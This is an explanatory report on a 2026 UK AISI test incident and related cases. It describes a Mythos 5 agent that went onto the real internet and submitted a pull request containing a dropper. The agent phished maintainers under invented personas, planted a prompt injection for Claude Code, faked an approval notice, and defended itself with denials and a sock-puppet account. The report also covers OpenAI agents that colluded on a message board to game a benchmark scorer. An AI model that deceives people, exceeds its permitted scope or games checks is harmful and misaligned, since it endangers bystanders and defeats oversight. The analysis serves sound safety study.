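# AI agents that keep up a cover story under suspicion, and why network defences miss them

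## What agents, pull requests and network controls are

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or email. Businesses use agents to write software and handle long office tasks. Security researchers also set them hacking exercises to find out what a criminal could do with a model, and in 2026 several of those exercises spilled over onto the real internet. Most of the publicly known cases were break-ins, in which an agent entered a computer without permission. In July 2026, an agent under test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that evaluates advanced models, instead tried to persuade people to let it in. It kept up a false account of its code after a stranger called the code malware.

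### How an agent works through a long task

A language model by itself only takes in text and produces more text. A developer turns it into an agent by adding a program that carries out the model's requests. When the model requests a command, the program runs it and adds the output to the model's input, which the model uses to write its next request. The model usually reasons in writing before each request, and this text is called its chain of thought.

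An agent can take one action after another without a human stepping in. In an alignment assessment of four incidents from its own cybersecurity tests, Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, estimated that each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, with the agent alternating between reasoning and tool calls throughout. One of those agents took more than 2,000 actions. Unless someone reads the log during the run, the operators find out what the agent did only after the run ends.

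Investigators rely heavily on an agent's chain of thought because it is the closest thing they have to a record of why the agent acted. The record is imperfect because, as Anthropic notes, models do not always write down everything that goes into a decision.

Every command, result and line of reasoning takes up room in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. Engineers measure it in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Problems start well before the window is full. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Isabella He, 2026) cites studies in which models recalled the contents of their context less accurately as it grew.

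The usual remedy is compaction. As Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes it, the model writes a summary that replaces the older turns, then continues the task. AISI's testing software also has this feature, and its manual page *Compaction* lists a setting that warns the model to save what it needs to a memory file first. After compaction, an agent ten hours into a job works from its own notes on the early hours instead of the full record. A password or a doubt from those hours remains available to the agent only if the summary includes it.

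Anthropic saw something of this kind when it paused one incident transcript at many points and asked the model, Claude Mythos 5, whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly before the run's second compaction, the model almost never said they might. Just afterwards, it said so in about 40% of its answers. This is a single run, and the jump may be due as much to what the summary left out as to what it included, but it makes the summary a natural place to experiment. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added facts to a summary from the July run and let the agent continue in a simulation, to see whether knowing those facts would have changed what it did.

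### Capture-the-flag exercises and cyber ranges

Testers usually measure an agent's hacking skill with capture the flag, a game that human security specialists have played for decades. They hide a piece of secret information, the flag, on a machine, and the agent has to break in and retrieve it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which the model also gets a fictional scenario, such as a job at an invented company, but no instructions on how to get the flag.

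AISI sets its challenges on a cyber range, a simulated network that mimics the systems of a real organisation. The agent runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should keep its actions from reaching anything else. This isolation can be partial. AISI's virtual machines shut the agents off from the institute's other systems, but AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the testers had left internet access open on purpose so that agents could download the tools they needed. A later post, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), adds that an attacker would have the same access. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) found that choice the most surprising part of the incident. In Anthropic's tests, by contrast, the prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access anyway.

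Testers also switch off the misuse filters, because otherwise they would mostly be measuring the filters rather than what the underlying model can do. Commercial models come with classifiers, separate programs that watch for dangerous requests and block them, and a capture-the-flag exercise is a request to hack something. When Anthropic ran three of its commercial cyber classifiers over the incident transcripts, all three triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions describe an attack.

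Turning off a filter leaves the model's safety training in place, so an agent tested without the filter can still decline to harm a bystander. Whether it does depends on its alignment, which AISI (2026) explains as whether a model reliably acts as people intend and respects the limits they have given it. Companies keep "helpful-only" versions, which lack safety training, for some tests, but Anthropic says the models in its incidents were not of that kind.

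A good range looks real, which makes the results harder to interpret. An agent shows simulation awareness when it states or suspects that its surroundings are simulated, and evaluation awareness when it states or suspects that someone is testing its alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues separate the two because they can distort a test in opposite directions. An agent that thinks the people it meets are simulated may do things to them that it would not do to real people, so the test overstates the danger. If the agent suspects an alignment test, it may behave better than it otherwise would, and the test then understates the danger.

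The agent can also be wrong about where it is. Sometimes this is an honest mistake, and sometimes it comes from motivated reasoning, in which the model bends the evidence towards the conclusion that lets it go on with its task. A driver who is late for a meeting may decide that a no-parking sign must apply only to lorries, but would have read it correctly with an hour to spare. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* uses the term "motivated reasoning", and the company's later assessment uses "biased reasoning" to mean much the same.

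### How an open-source project takes in outside code

Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, copy and change. The code lives in a repository, which holds the project's files and a record of changes to them. Each entry in that record is a commit, a saved set of changes with the author's name, a date, a short message and the lines the author added or removed. The commits in order make up the commit history. Anyone can copy a public repository, but only a few people, called maintainers, can change the official version. Many maintainers are volunteers.

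An outsider who wants to fix a bug copies the repository, makes the change in the copy and opens a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer must approve before it takes effect. On GitHub, the code-hosting site involved in the July incident, each pull request has a page that shows the contributor's description, the commits, a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code, and a thread where the maintainer or anyone else with an account can comment. If the maintainer is satisfied, they merge the change into the official version.

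Projects often have automatic checks that build and test the proposed code. Running a stranger's code is risky, and according to the security firm Red Sky Alliance, GitHub holds those checks on a first-time contributor's pull request until a maintainer approves them. The comparison shows reviewers which lines would change, but they may still have to work out what those lines would do on a user's machine. A short, dull-looking line can fetch a larger program from somewhere else. Busy reviewers rely on other signs, such as the contributor's track record or a comment from somebody who has tried the change, but these are reliable only if the accounts behind them are trustworthy. Contributors can also edit their own comments and, while the request is open, replace the commits they have proposed.

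An attacker who gets malicious code past review has carried out a supply-chain attack, planting the code in something that victims install themselves rather than breaking into their machines one by one. Attackers can also plant code in public package registries, from which programmers download ready-made components. A newer method is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for an AI coding assistant in a bug report or a comment. This can work because some maintainers use assistants that read whatever is in the repository.

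### Exploits, false identities and cover stories

An exploit is a technique that uses a technical flaw to make a system do what its owner did not intend. If the flaw was previously unknown, security specialists call it a zero-day. This report uses "exploit-based incident" more broadly, for any case where an agent gains access through a technical flaw, a leaked credential or a misconfiguration. The methods can be simple. In the incidents Anthropic reported in July, the agents got in partly through weak passwords and services that required no login. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had used a zero-day to leave their test environment.

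In social engineering, an attacker deceives or pressures someone into giving them access, for instance with an email written for that one recipient (spear-phishing). A sock puppet is a false identity that someone uses to pretend to be an independent person. AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, describes an example from July in which the agent created a second GitHub account that posed as another human user and endorsed the agent's own pull request.

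A cover story is a false, innocent account of one's actions, kept consistent under questioning. Knowing what the questioner has already found out helps keep it consistent. Using that knowledge is an example of social modelling, which means choosing actions based on what other people believe, suspect or are likely to conclude.

Suppose an employee has charged a family dinner to the company and tells the auditor that it was dinner with a client. What the employee says next depends on what the auditor already knows. If the auditor has only the card statement, the employee adds nothing. If the auditor produces a receipt with two children's meals on it, the employee says the client brought children. If the auditor has already phoned the client, the employee stops claiming that the dinner was with a client and apologises for handing in the wrong receipt.

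Another employee might repeat "client dinner" whatever the auditor produced. That would also be a cover story, though a poor one, and telling it would require no social modelling. The difference matters when investigators read an agent's transcript, because a bare denial is consistent with either behaviour. A story that shifts as other people learn more, or reasoning that mentions what they are likely to think, would be better evidence of social modelling. Even then, the term describes only how an agent picks its actions, and leaves open whether anything inside the model resembles a human belief about another mind.

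### What network controls and monitors observe

A network-level control is a rule or device that allows, blocks or flags traffic by its source, destination, protocol, volume or timing. Encryption largely determines what such a control can observe. When an agent posts a comment on GitHub, its machine splits the message into packets. Each packet carries the sender's and recipient's network addresses in readable form, along with a port number that identifies which service on the receiving computer should handle it. GitHub, like nearly every large website, encrypts the rest, so no one in between can read the text of the comment, the account name or the particular page. The name of the site usually remains visible because the machine sends it unencrypted when looking up the site's address and opening the connection.

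A firewall compares packets with a set of rules and lets them through or drops them. A list of permitted sites is a stricter rule that lets a machine reach only those sites. A proxy receives a machine's request for a site, makes the connection on its behalf and logs the request. Some organisations also have the proxy decrypt the traffic, inspect it and encrypt it again, which works only if their machines trust the proxy's own certificate. Such a proxy can read all the traffic it decrypts, including passwords, so it needs careful protection itself. Traffic monitoring records connections and raises an alarm when the pattern looks unusual.

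| Control | What it works from | What it learns from one encrypted GitHub comment |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall | Addresses, ports, protocols | A machine is exchanging packets with a GitHub address |
| List of permitted sites | Site names or addresses | Whether GitHub is on the list |
| Proxy without decryption | Requested site, time, volume | Which machine contacted GitHub, when, and how much it sent |
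| Proxy with decryption | All of that plus the content | The page, the account and the words |
| Traffic monitoring | Connection records over time | Whether the destination, timing and volume are usual for that machine |

AISI's security team discovered the July agent after an alert about data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that passes traffic through a chain of relays to disguise where it comes from. The local network can't identify the traffic's final destination, but it can often detect that a machine is using Tor, which few machines have an ordinary reason to do. None of these controls, even those that inspect the full text, can determine from the traffic alone whether a comment is true.

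AI developers use "monitor" to mean a system, often another AI model, that reads an agent's actions or reasoning and flags or blocks what looks harmful. Because it reads the agent's own transcript, network encryption doesn't stop it from working. Some monitors run live, such as the classifier in the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which checks proposed actions before they run and gives the agent the reason when it denies one. Offline monitors read transcripts afterwards. AISI had no live monitor on the July test but has since added monitoring that runs during its evaluations.

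## What happened in the UK test of July 2026

The test started as a routine comparison between two cyber ranges, one AISI already used and one that was new. AISI tested seven models on them, for 122 runs in total. In each run, an agent worked alone on a capture-the-flag challenge. Between 25 and 28 July, some agents went beyond the ranges and acted against real people and organisations on the open internet. AISI filed the case as INC-2026-07-28-01 and disclosed it on 4 August.

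### How AISI set up the runs

The two ranges were called DL-v1 and DL-v2, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, and DL-v2 was harder. AISI ran both with open internet access and without the developers' misuse filters, as other testers of advanced models commonly did. The institute already had fine-grained network controls on all its evaluations except the cyber tests. It had accepted the risk of open access with earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable.

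AISI also had not told the agents to avoid social engineering or to stay off the open internet while attempting the challenge. The institute explained that it had previously been unclear whether a model with alignment training needed such instructions. By contrast, human penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own systems, normally work under a written agreement that lists the permitted targets and states whether they may deceive staff.

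SC Media reports that testers also gave some agents on DL-v2 the prompt meant for DL-v1. AISI found that in a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to conclude wrongly that the challenge had no solution within the permitted scope. AISI thinks there is good reason to expect a model to try more creative methods and break more rules when a task is nearly impossible. But the mistake doesn't explain all the unsanctioned actions, because in some runs the agent took them even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the range as intended.

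### Nineteen actions in ten runs

AISI went back through all 122 runs and found 19 actions beyond the scope of the test. They came from ten runs and only two of the seven models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
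| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) notes that Anthropic has since given the same figure for Mythos 5.

AISI's total of 19 counts distinct actions, not separate attacks. Most of them belonged to one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, with a handful of related actions elsewhere. The total is also not weighted by severity. An attempt to put malicious code into a public project is far more serious than some of the other actions AISI found, such as an agent's appeal against the suspension of its GitHub account.

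### A mistaken target

The most serious run lasted about 34.5 hours. On his blog, Willison describes a diagram of the run from AISI's technical report. It shows three stages: the agent picked a target, attacked it in several ways, and tried to cover up after someone detected the malware. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the agent spent 34 hours trying to get its code in, which is a slight overstatement because those hours include the time it spent finding a project to attack.

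The agent's task was to solve a challenge on AISI's simulated network. It searched the public internet for words connected with the exercise's setting and found a real GitHub repository, which it appears to have mistaken for part of the challenge. SC Media reports that the project was myNetwork, and that the agent had earlier found a domain name in the stored results of recent address lookups while exploring its sandbox. It then researched the developer online and found that the developer's email address used the same domain. From this, the agent concluded that it could take control of a target machine inside the simulated network by infecting myNetwork or myPhotos, another project by the same developer.

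This was weak evidence, because many unrelated people can have email addresses at one domain, and a computer looks up plenty of names that have nothing to do with the task. Neither project was part of the exercise, and the developer did not know that AISI was running one.

The projects and their maintainers were only a means to the agent's aim. AISI concluded that the agent did all this to complete its assigned task and that nobody had told it to deceive anyone. Even so, deception was part of the plan, which required a person to approve malicious code in the belief that it was harmless. The agent's mistake about the repository changed who would be affected, but the plan would have been the same without it.

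### The pull request and the messages

After choosing the project, the agent researched its maintainers. It created a GitHub account and opened a pull request that it presented as a fix for a crash. According to AISI's diagram of the exchange, the agent added that it had done a quick self-review and thought the change was ready to merge. Maintainers routinely see requests like this, but this one contained a dropper, a small program that installs other malicious software.

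The agent was trying to reach one machine on a simulated network. If the maintainer had merged the code, it could have run on an unknown number of real computers, belonging to people who installed the update and had nothing to do with the test.

While the decision was pending, the agent used invented personas to email both developers it had identified, and it sent five file transfers through an online service. Some of these messages were meant to persuade the developers to accept the change. Others carried malicious downloads, and SC Media reports that the agent was seeking GitHub credentials from the developers' machines so that it could merge the pull request itself.

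That second purpose complicates the common description of the run as an attempt at persuasion. The agent was trying to deceive the maintainer into giving approval and, at the same time, to steal credentials that would have made approval unnecessary. Both attempts still depended on a person believing a false message, since somebody had to open the file.

### Instructions planted for other AI tools

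Some of the agent's messages were meant for software. On the myPhotos project, it opened an issue (GitHub's term for a bug report or request) containing a hidden prompt injection meant for the developer's coding assistant, Claude Code. If the developer had asked the assistant to look into the supposed bug, the hidden text might have led it to run malicious code on the developer's computer.

The agent also left a message for the next AI agent, written to look like an automated notice, which falsely stated that the pull request had been approved and only needed to be merged. An assistant that believed the notice might have merged the request without further checks. AISI classed all of these attempts as unsuccessful.

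The pull request, the emails and the planted instructions gave the agent several chances at the same result. The maintainer could approve the code, a developer could open a file, or an assistant could act on a false report, and any one of these might have been enough. The approaches also relied on different weaknesses, so a maintainer who read every line of the pull request might still have been exposed to the hidden text in a bug report on another project.

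### The public warning and the refusal

Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, raised the alarm on GitHub by posting a public warning that the pull request contained malware and that the maintainer should not merge it. He had no role in managing either project or in AISI's test. While investigating, he also found the booby-trapped issue on myPhotos. AISI's report calls him only "PERSON_C", but Reuters later published his name.

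The agent denied the accusation, altered the code it had proposed, and used a second account to post an endorsement while posing as an independent user. AISI found that it also considered starting again under a new identity.

The agent came closest to a successful intrusion when Demir tested the malicious code inside a container, an isolated environment on his own machine. It briefly had full control of the container. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* reports that the agent examined its surroundings, tried to secure lasting access and watched for GitHub credentials. It obtained none, and AISI found no evidence that it got out of the container. If Demir had run the code directly on his computer, the agent would have had access to much more.

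Sources differ on when this happened. SC Media places a test of the code after the two GitHub accounts replied to Demir, but AISI's diagram groups the test with the attacks that came before the cover-up. He may have run the code more than once, or the diagram may group events by type rather than strictly by time.

The maintainer closed the pull request for security reasons and confirmed that it contained a dropper. The malicious code never entered the official version.

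### Notes left for other agents

The remaining actions were mostly less serious, but one affects how much can be concluded from the figures. An agent posted messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and left instructions for reusing its accounts and other material. Later agents found the instructions and used what it had left. SC Media describes one repository as a message board.

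AISI had intended the runs to be separate, but every agent could reach GitHub, so agents could share information through a public page there. Chaos Labs heads this part of its account "Separate Agents Form a Swarm", which suggests more organisation than AISI reported. AISI described an offer of help, some reusable accounts, and agents that came across them. Even this makes it a problem to treat nine runs out of 43 as the rate at which Mythos 5 misbehaves. If an agent goes out of bounds partly because it has found an account that another agent left behind, the two runs are not independent evidence.

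According to Chaos Labs, the agent in one Mythos 5 run created 145 GitHub repositories and published 33 releases, which are packaged versions of software for others to download. Among the lesser actions, SC Media also lists several malicious repositories, which led GitHub to suspend the account responsible, and the agent's appeal against the suspension. In other cases, agents opened hidden connections that made malicious tools running in the test environment reachable from the public internet.

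AISI found that the agents explored the sandbox, as agents often do, but did not try to break out of it or attack the institute's own systems. They had permission to use the internet, but not for what they did with it.

### Detection and containment

The alert about Tor traffic came on the morning of 28 July, after the agent had used Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious pull request. AISI declared a security incident, and within an hour of the alert it had ended all evaluation runs and isolated the machines involved.

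AISI responded quickly to the alert, but the alert came late. The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, and the agent in the main run had attempted its attack on a real project before anyone at the institute looked. The alert came from AISI's general security monitoring because the evaluation had no live monitor of its own.

The institute also cut off its own staff's access to its most capable models. According to SC Media, these were Mythos 5, Mythos Preview, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two of which had no part in the 19 actions. Over the following hours and days, researchers reviewed the full set of runs through automated transcript searches and expert reading. AISI already knew about the run that triggered the alert, but without this review it might have missed the other nine.

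AISI then informed GitHub, which confirmed that some of the activity had broken its terms of service and worked with AISI to remove what the agents had left on the site and notify the users the agents had interacted with. AISI also contacted the maintainer, Demir, Anthropic and OpenAI. It arranged to share the transcripts for review with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and analyses incidents. Järviniemi and colleagues explain in the institute's later alignment investigation that a small number of researchers at AISI and Anthropic also worked from the unredacted transcripts, and that each organisation published its own analysis.

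### What AISI concluded about harm

AISI concluded that its investigations "have not evidenced any resulting real-world harm". This is a more limited claim than saying that no harm occurred, but it has good support: the maintainer rejected the code, the agent took nothing from Demir's container, and AISI searched every run for similar behaviour. AISI acknowledged that some actions had a limited effect in the real world, though in contained circumstances. A student and a maintainer also spent time dealing with an attack that a government test had produced, which most people would count as a loss even if it isn't harm in AISI's sense.

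AISI wrote that several of the attempts came close to succeeding, and that the outcome in those cases depended on people being vigilant. No technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent from doing the same thing.

The disclosure came days after Anthropic and OpenAI had revealed incidents of their own. Out-Law News, the legal news service of the firm Pinsent Masons, reported that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off how powerful the companies' models were. That is hard to believe of the AISI case, because the institute does not sell models and its report reflected badly on its own safety practices. There is also outside evidence, including GitHub's confirmation and Demir's account to Reuters.

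Liu and Gold, in *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident*, report that AISI had never before seen "deception of this severity" aimed at a real person, outside a simulation and without prompting. Each of these qualifiers narrows the claim, since models had already deceived people in experiments and agents had already broken into real systems. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that by October Anthropic had also judged its own model's behaviour to be severe.

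AISI asked readers to interpret the incident cautiously, because it had seen only a small number of events under very specific conditions and could not say how likely the behaviour would be elsewhere. Its own design choices had partly made the behaviour possible. The public cannot buy the models in the configuration AISI tested, and AISI had no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. These are good reasons not to use the run to predict how an ordinary customer's agent will behave. They are less reassuring about other laboratories and evaluators because, as AISI noted, open internet access and disabled filters had been common in tests of this kind.

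AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario. According to SC Media, some passages of the agent's reasoning suggested that it had recognised it was in the real world, while others suggested that it thought it was in the test environment.

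## Three explanations of the incident and what each would fix

AISI's disclosure described fairly clearly what the agent did, but people disagreed about why. Some blamed the test, which put an agent with a hacking task and no misuse filters on the open internet. AISI stressed that a model had deceived real people without anyone prompting it to. By the autumn, AISI and Anthropic were also asking whether the model's training had gone wrong. Each explanation suggests a different remedy: isolating the tests, protecting the people an agent might deceive, or changing how developers train models.

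### A hacking task on an open network

Willison (2026) gave the bluntest version of the first explanation the day after the disclosure. With the network open and the classifiers off, he found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents began attacking real targets. Semafor points to the task. The agents were taking a test of offensive hacking, and in that sense they were doing what the testers had asked. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* finds that all of that summer's hacking incidents likewise involved a test of hacking ability and safeguards that the testers had deliberately turned off.

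Seen this way, even the false identities are arguably unsurprising. Phishing and posing as other people are standard techniques among human attackers. The agents were being tested on how well they knew such techniques, and nobody had told them not to use these.

Anthropic at first explained its own incidents in much the same way, describing them in July as closer to operational failures than to failures of the model. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* reports that a misunderstanding with Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner, had left the test environment connected to the internet, and that the models then treated real systems as part of the exercise. In one case, a model was supposed to attack a fictional company that had the same name as a real website. The model could not reach the fictional target, so it searched online and compromised the real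 site. Checking the connection and the name beforehand could have prevented this without changing the model.

The remedy is isolation. Anthropic has since asked everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to run hacking tests in a hardened sandbox that connects only to the model. Testers should verify this before every evaluation and have the model try to break out under close supervision. They should also confirm that the challenge has a solution. Anthropic wants limits worded as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as descriptions of the environment ("You do not have internet access"). A description can be false, as it was in Anthropic's tests, and the agent may then doubt that anything it sees is real. AISI has made similar changes and now requires its testers to justify internet access each time.

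Some critics went further and suspected Anthropic and OpenAI of disclosing the incidents for publicity, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* says both companies were accused of fearmongering. The charge fits well with the set-up explanation, because if the result was predictable, presenting it as a shock makes an ordinary testing mistake sound like a breakthrough. In *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) called it "very bad news" that so many people still believed the incidents were marketing.

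### Deception of people as a new kind of risk

AISI accepted that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour, but thought the behaviour still mattered. It called the agent's conduct "possible, sustained, and new". AISI explained that deception by a model in pursuit of a goal had been largely theoretical until recently. The agent also kept going for hours, including after a member of the public had exposed it.

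Semafor contrasts the July agent with the earlier incidents, in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models hacked outside organisations but made no obvious attempt to con a human. The July agent tailored its methods to the people it was writing to. According to The Decoder, it switched to Danish to deceive a maintainer who spoke it.

Anthropic had also tried to teach the model to be honest. The company publishes a constitution describing how Claude should behave, and Semafor quotes its statement that Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive". This rule applies whether or not a tester has switched off a cyber classifier. By October, Bot Mutiny reports, Anthropic was calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". People who hold this view can accept everything Willison says about the network and still be troubled, because open internet access explains how the agent could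 reach a maintainer but not why a model trained to be honest lied to one.

The argument about safety starts from AISI's finding that "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier" stopped the attack. Once a software company knows about a flaw, it can release a patch that protects everyone who installs it, whereas a volunteer's caution protects only that volunteer's project, and only while the volunteer is paying attention.

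Under this explanation, defences should protect people and the records they rely on. AISI advises organisations to verify outside code and contributions carefully, to make cyber security a board responsibility, and to require Cyber Essentials, a UK government-backed security standard, throughout their supply chains. Although AISI called the behaviour new, most of this advice is familiar, and AISI says standard precautions remain the most effective response.

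Two less familiar measures would also help reviewers. Because the agent edited its earlier activity and supplied its own endorsement, reviewers need a history that contributors cannot rewrite and a way to check that two accounts belong to different people. AISI expects such precautions to matter more as models improve. It also warns that capable agents could cause harm inside research laboratories by acting beyond their authority, without anyone intending misuse.

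### Habits learned in training

A third group of explanations concerns the model itself. In September, Anthropic withdrew its description of its own incidents as closer to operational failures. It said it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about being in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards believing it was in a simulation, and that the model was reckless, meaning it kept trying to solve its task even when this could cause harm.

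Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) then examined what the July runs revealed about Mythos 5's alignment. In AISI's own investigation, published the same day, Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that the model was probably engaging in motivated reasoning and offer a hypothesis about where this came from.

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. Suppose a model working on a hacking exercise finds a route that might belong to a stranger. It scores nothing if it decides that the route is out of bounds and stops, but it sometimes succeeds if it decides that the route must be part of the exercise and carries on. The score doesn't depend on whether the reasoning was sound, so over thousands of attempts the training could favour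 models that reach whichever conclusion lets them finish. Järviniemi and colleagues call their evidence for this "relatively indirect" because they did not have details of how Anthropic trained the model.

The Decoder reports that John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, has suggested a different mechanism, which builds on research he took part in. Developers turn a raw language model into an assistant with many separate batches of training data, each meant to teach one behaviour. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model can learn to recognise a batch by superficial features and then show the matching behaviour wherever those features appear. When asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. Some feature of the question had apparently triggered a habit of contradicting the user, even though the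 model gave the correct sum.

Schulman's hypothesis applies this to hacking tests. A model may learn honesty and restraint mainly from conversations, and learn to hack from capture-the-flag exercises, where only finding the flag counts. Given a target network and a flag on AISI's range, the model would have treated the task as another such exercise and focused only on the flag. It would still have the safety habits it learned elsewhere, but they would not carry over. In this account, the model need not have any hidden wish to deceive, and its good behaviour in ordinary conversation would be weak evidence of how it acts during a hacking exercise.

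Some of Murray and colleagues' examples come close to the pattern Schulman has in mind, though they did not study hacking. They gave Google's Gemini 3 code whose comments suggested that the programmer was in distress. The model carried on analysing the code and called the comments "distracting and unsettling". The researchers say that models often become very task-focused when working with code. They also traced several odd habits of Tülu 3, a model whose developers have released all its training data, to patterns in that data, but nobody outside Anthropic can do the same for Mythos 5.

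Anthropic has put more weight on faulty training tasks. Some can be solved only by cheating, and others let a model earn the reward without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. To test their effect, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training environments that its staff had found to be open to cheating. In simulations, some of them based on the AISI incident, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked third parties. The same model before that training and the company's public models misbehaved less. The experiment shows that bad training tasks can produce this kind of harmful persistence, but not that they did so in Mythos 5. Anthropic says that cheating in training is unlikely to be the only cause. When it later looked for the source of the biased reasoning, it found instances during training but no increase as training went on.

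Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* discusses a related case, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It argues that training an AI to complete tasks gives it goals based on success, including a drive to gain whatever abilities make success more likely. This explanation is broader than Schulman's, which ties the single-mindedness to particular kinds of task.

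If faulty tasks are the main cause, developers should find and repair them. During a month-long freeze in April, Anthropic flagged problems in more than 10% of its training environments and reinstated those environments only after fixing them. It admits, though, that its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. If Schulman is right, repairs would probably not be enough, because even a faultless hacking exercise can reward only capturing the flag. Developers would also need exercises that reward the model for stopping when the only way forward is through a stranger's computer. Some evidence suggests that additions of this general kind help. Anthropic found that mixing more alignment training into reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a separate test.

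### How far the explanations are compatible

Most people who hold these views accept more than one. They can do so consistently because the attack depended on an open connection, an agent willing to use it against strangers, and people it might deceive. AISI gave every run the same open internet, yet most of the agents stayed within bounds, so the connection cannot be the whole explanation. Without it, though, no agent could have reached a maintainer.

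Willison's main complaint about the AISI test was the missing network sandbox, but when he writes about Hugging Face he also points to training as a possible cause. OpenAI's timeline suggested that the break-in happened while the company was training a new model, and Willison suspected this was the key to what went wrong. In *Look at Them, Dancing*, mtslive joked that the cyber security industry could teach AI researchers to run a secure sandbox, but also saw truth in the more worrying interpretation. AISI says that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether [the models] behave as expected", and in the same post says that alignment failures contributed to the incident.

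### Where they part

The explanations conflict over whether the agent knew that its targets were real. If it believed the maintainer was a character in the exercise, the set-up explanation is strongest, and better information might have stopped the attack. But the agent could have dismissed that information if its reasoning was biased towards finishing the task. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by giving the model increasingly clear evidence. The question matters less to people who are mainly worried about deception, because the maintainer was a real person who received false messages whatever the agent believed.

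How closely the agent tracked what other people suspected matters much more to maintainers, because it affects how they should respond when they become suspicious and whether they should reveal everything they have found. After the public warning, the agent might simply have treated the objection as another obstacle and produced a denial, much as it would retry a failed command. That would fit Schulman's hypothesis well. But if it worked out what readers of the page now believed and chose its replies accordingly, then it also learned from each public question what it had to explain next. Willison's description of AISI's diagram includes a summary of the agent's reasoning about when to post the second account's endorsement so that it would look independent.

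People also disagree about whether isolation is enough. Anthropic believes its own incidents would not have happened if its test environments had been sealed as intended, and the same reasoning applies even more simply to AISI's open ranges. But Anthropic considers secure infrastructure only one of several necessary layers, and says Claude should behave well when the others fail. A sandbox can have flaws, as OpenAI found when its models escaped from one. Many agents outside testing also need the connections that a sealed sandbox removes. A company that uses an agent to contribute to open-source projects has to let it reach GitHub, create pull requests and reply to maintainers, and the July agent used these same permissions.

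## How deceiving people differs from breaking into machines

The AISI agent contacted the maintainer through an ordinary GitHub account and asked for approval of its code. In the other incidents that came to light in the summer of 2026, agents entered organisations' computers without asking anyone. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* describes the AISI agent's main strategy, in the news site's own words, as "social rather than technical". The same article reports AISI's narrower claim that neither OpenAI's incident nor Anthropic's involved deceiving humans.

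### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest of the break-ins began on 8 July, when OpenAI started a round of tests on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at the company studying what went wrong. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes how the agents found each other.

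Some tasks were accidentally impossible because the specified flaw gave no usable way in. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They noticed traces of other agents in the shared store from which they downloaded software packages, and one agent used the store to set up a message board. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 had taken part, sending over 70,000 messages and files.

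Most of these agents were trying to get a passing score. They soon worked out how the benchmark generated its flags, so they could produce the right flag for any task. But they believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not used the intended flaw. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, and the agents could have submitted their flags and passed. Instead, they searched Hugging Face for records of other ExploitGym runs to try to learn how the scorer worked.

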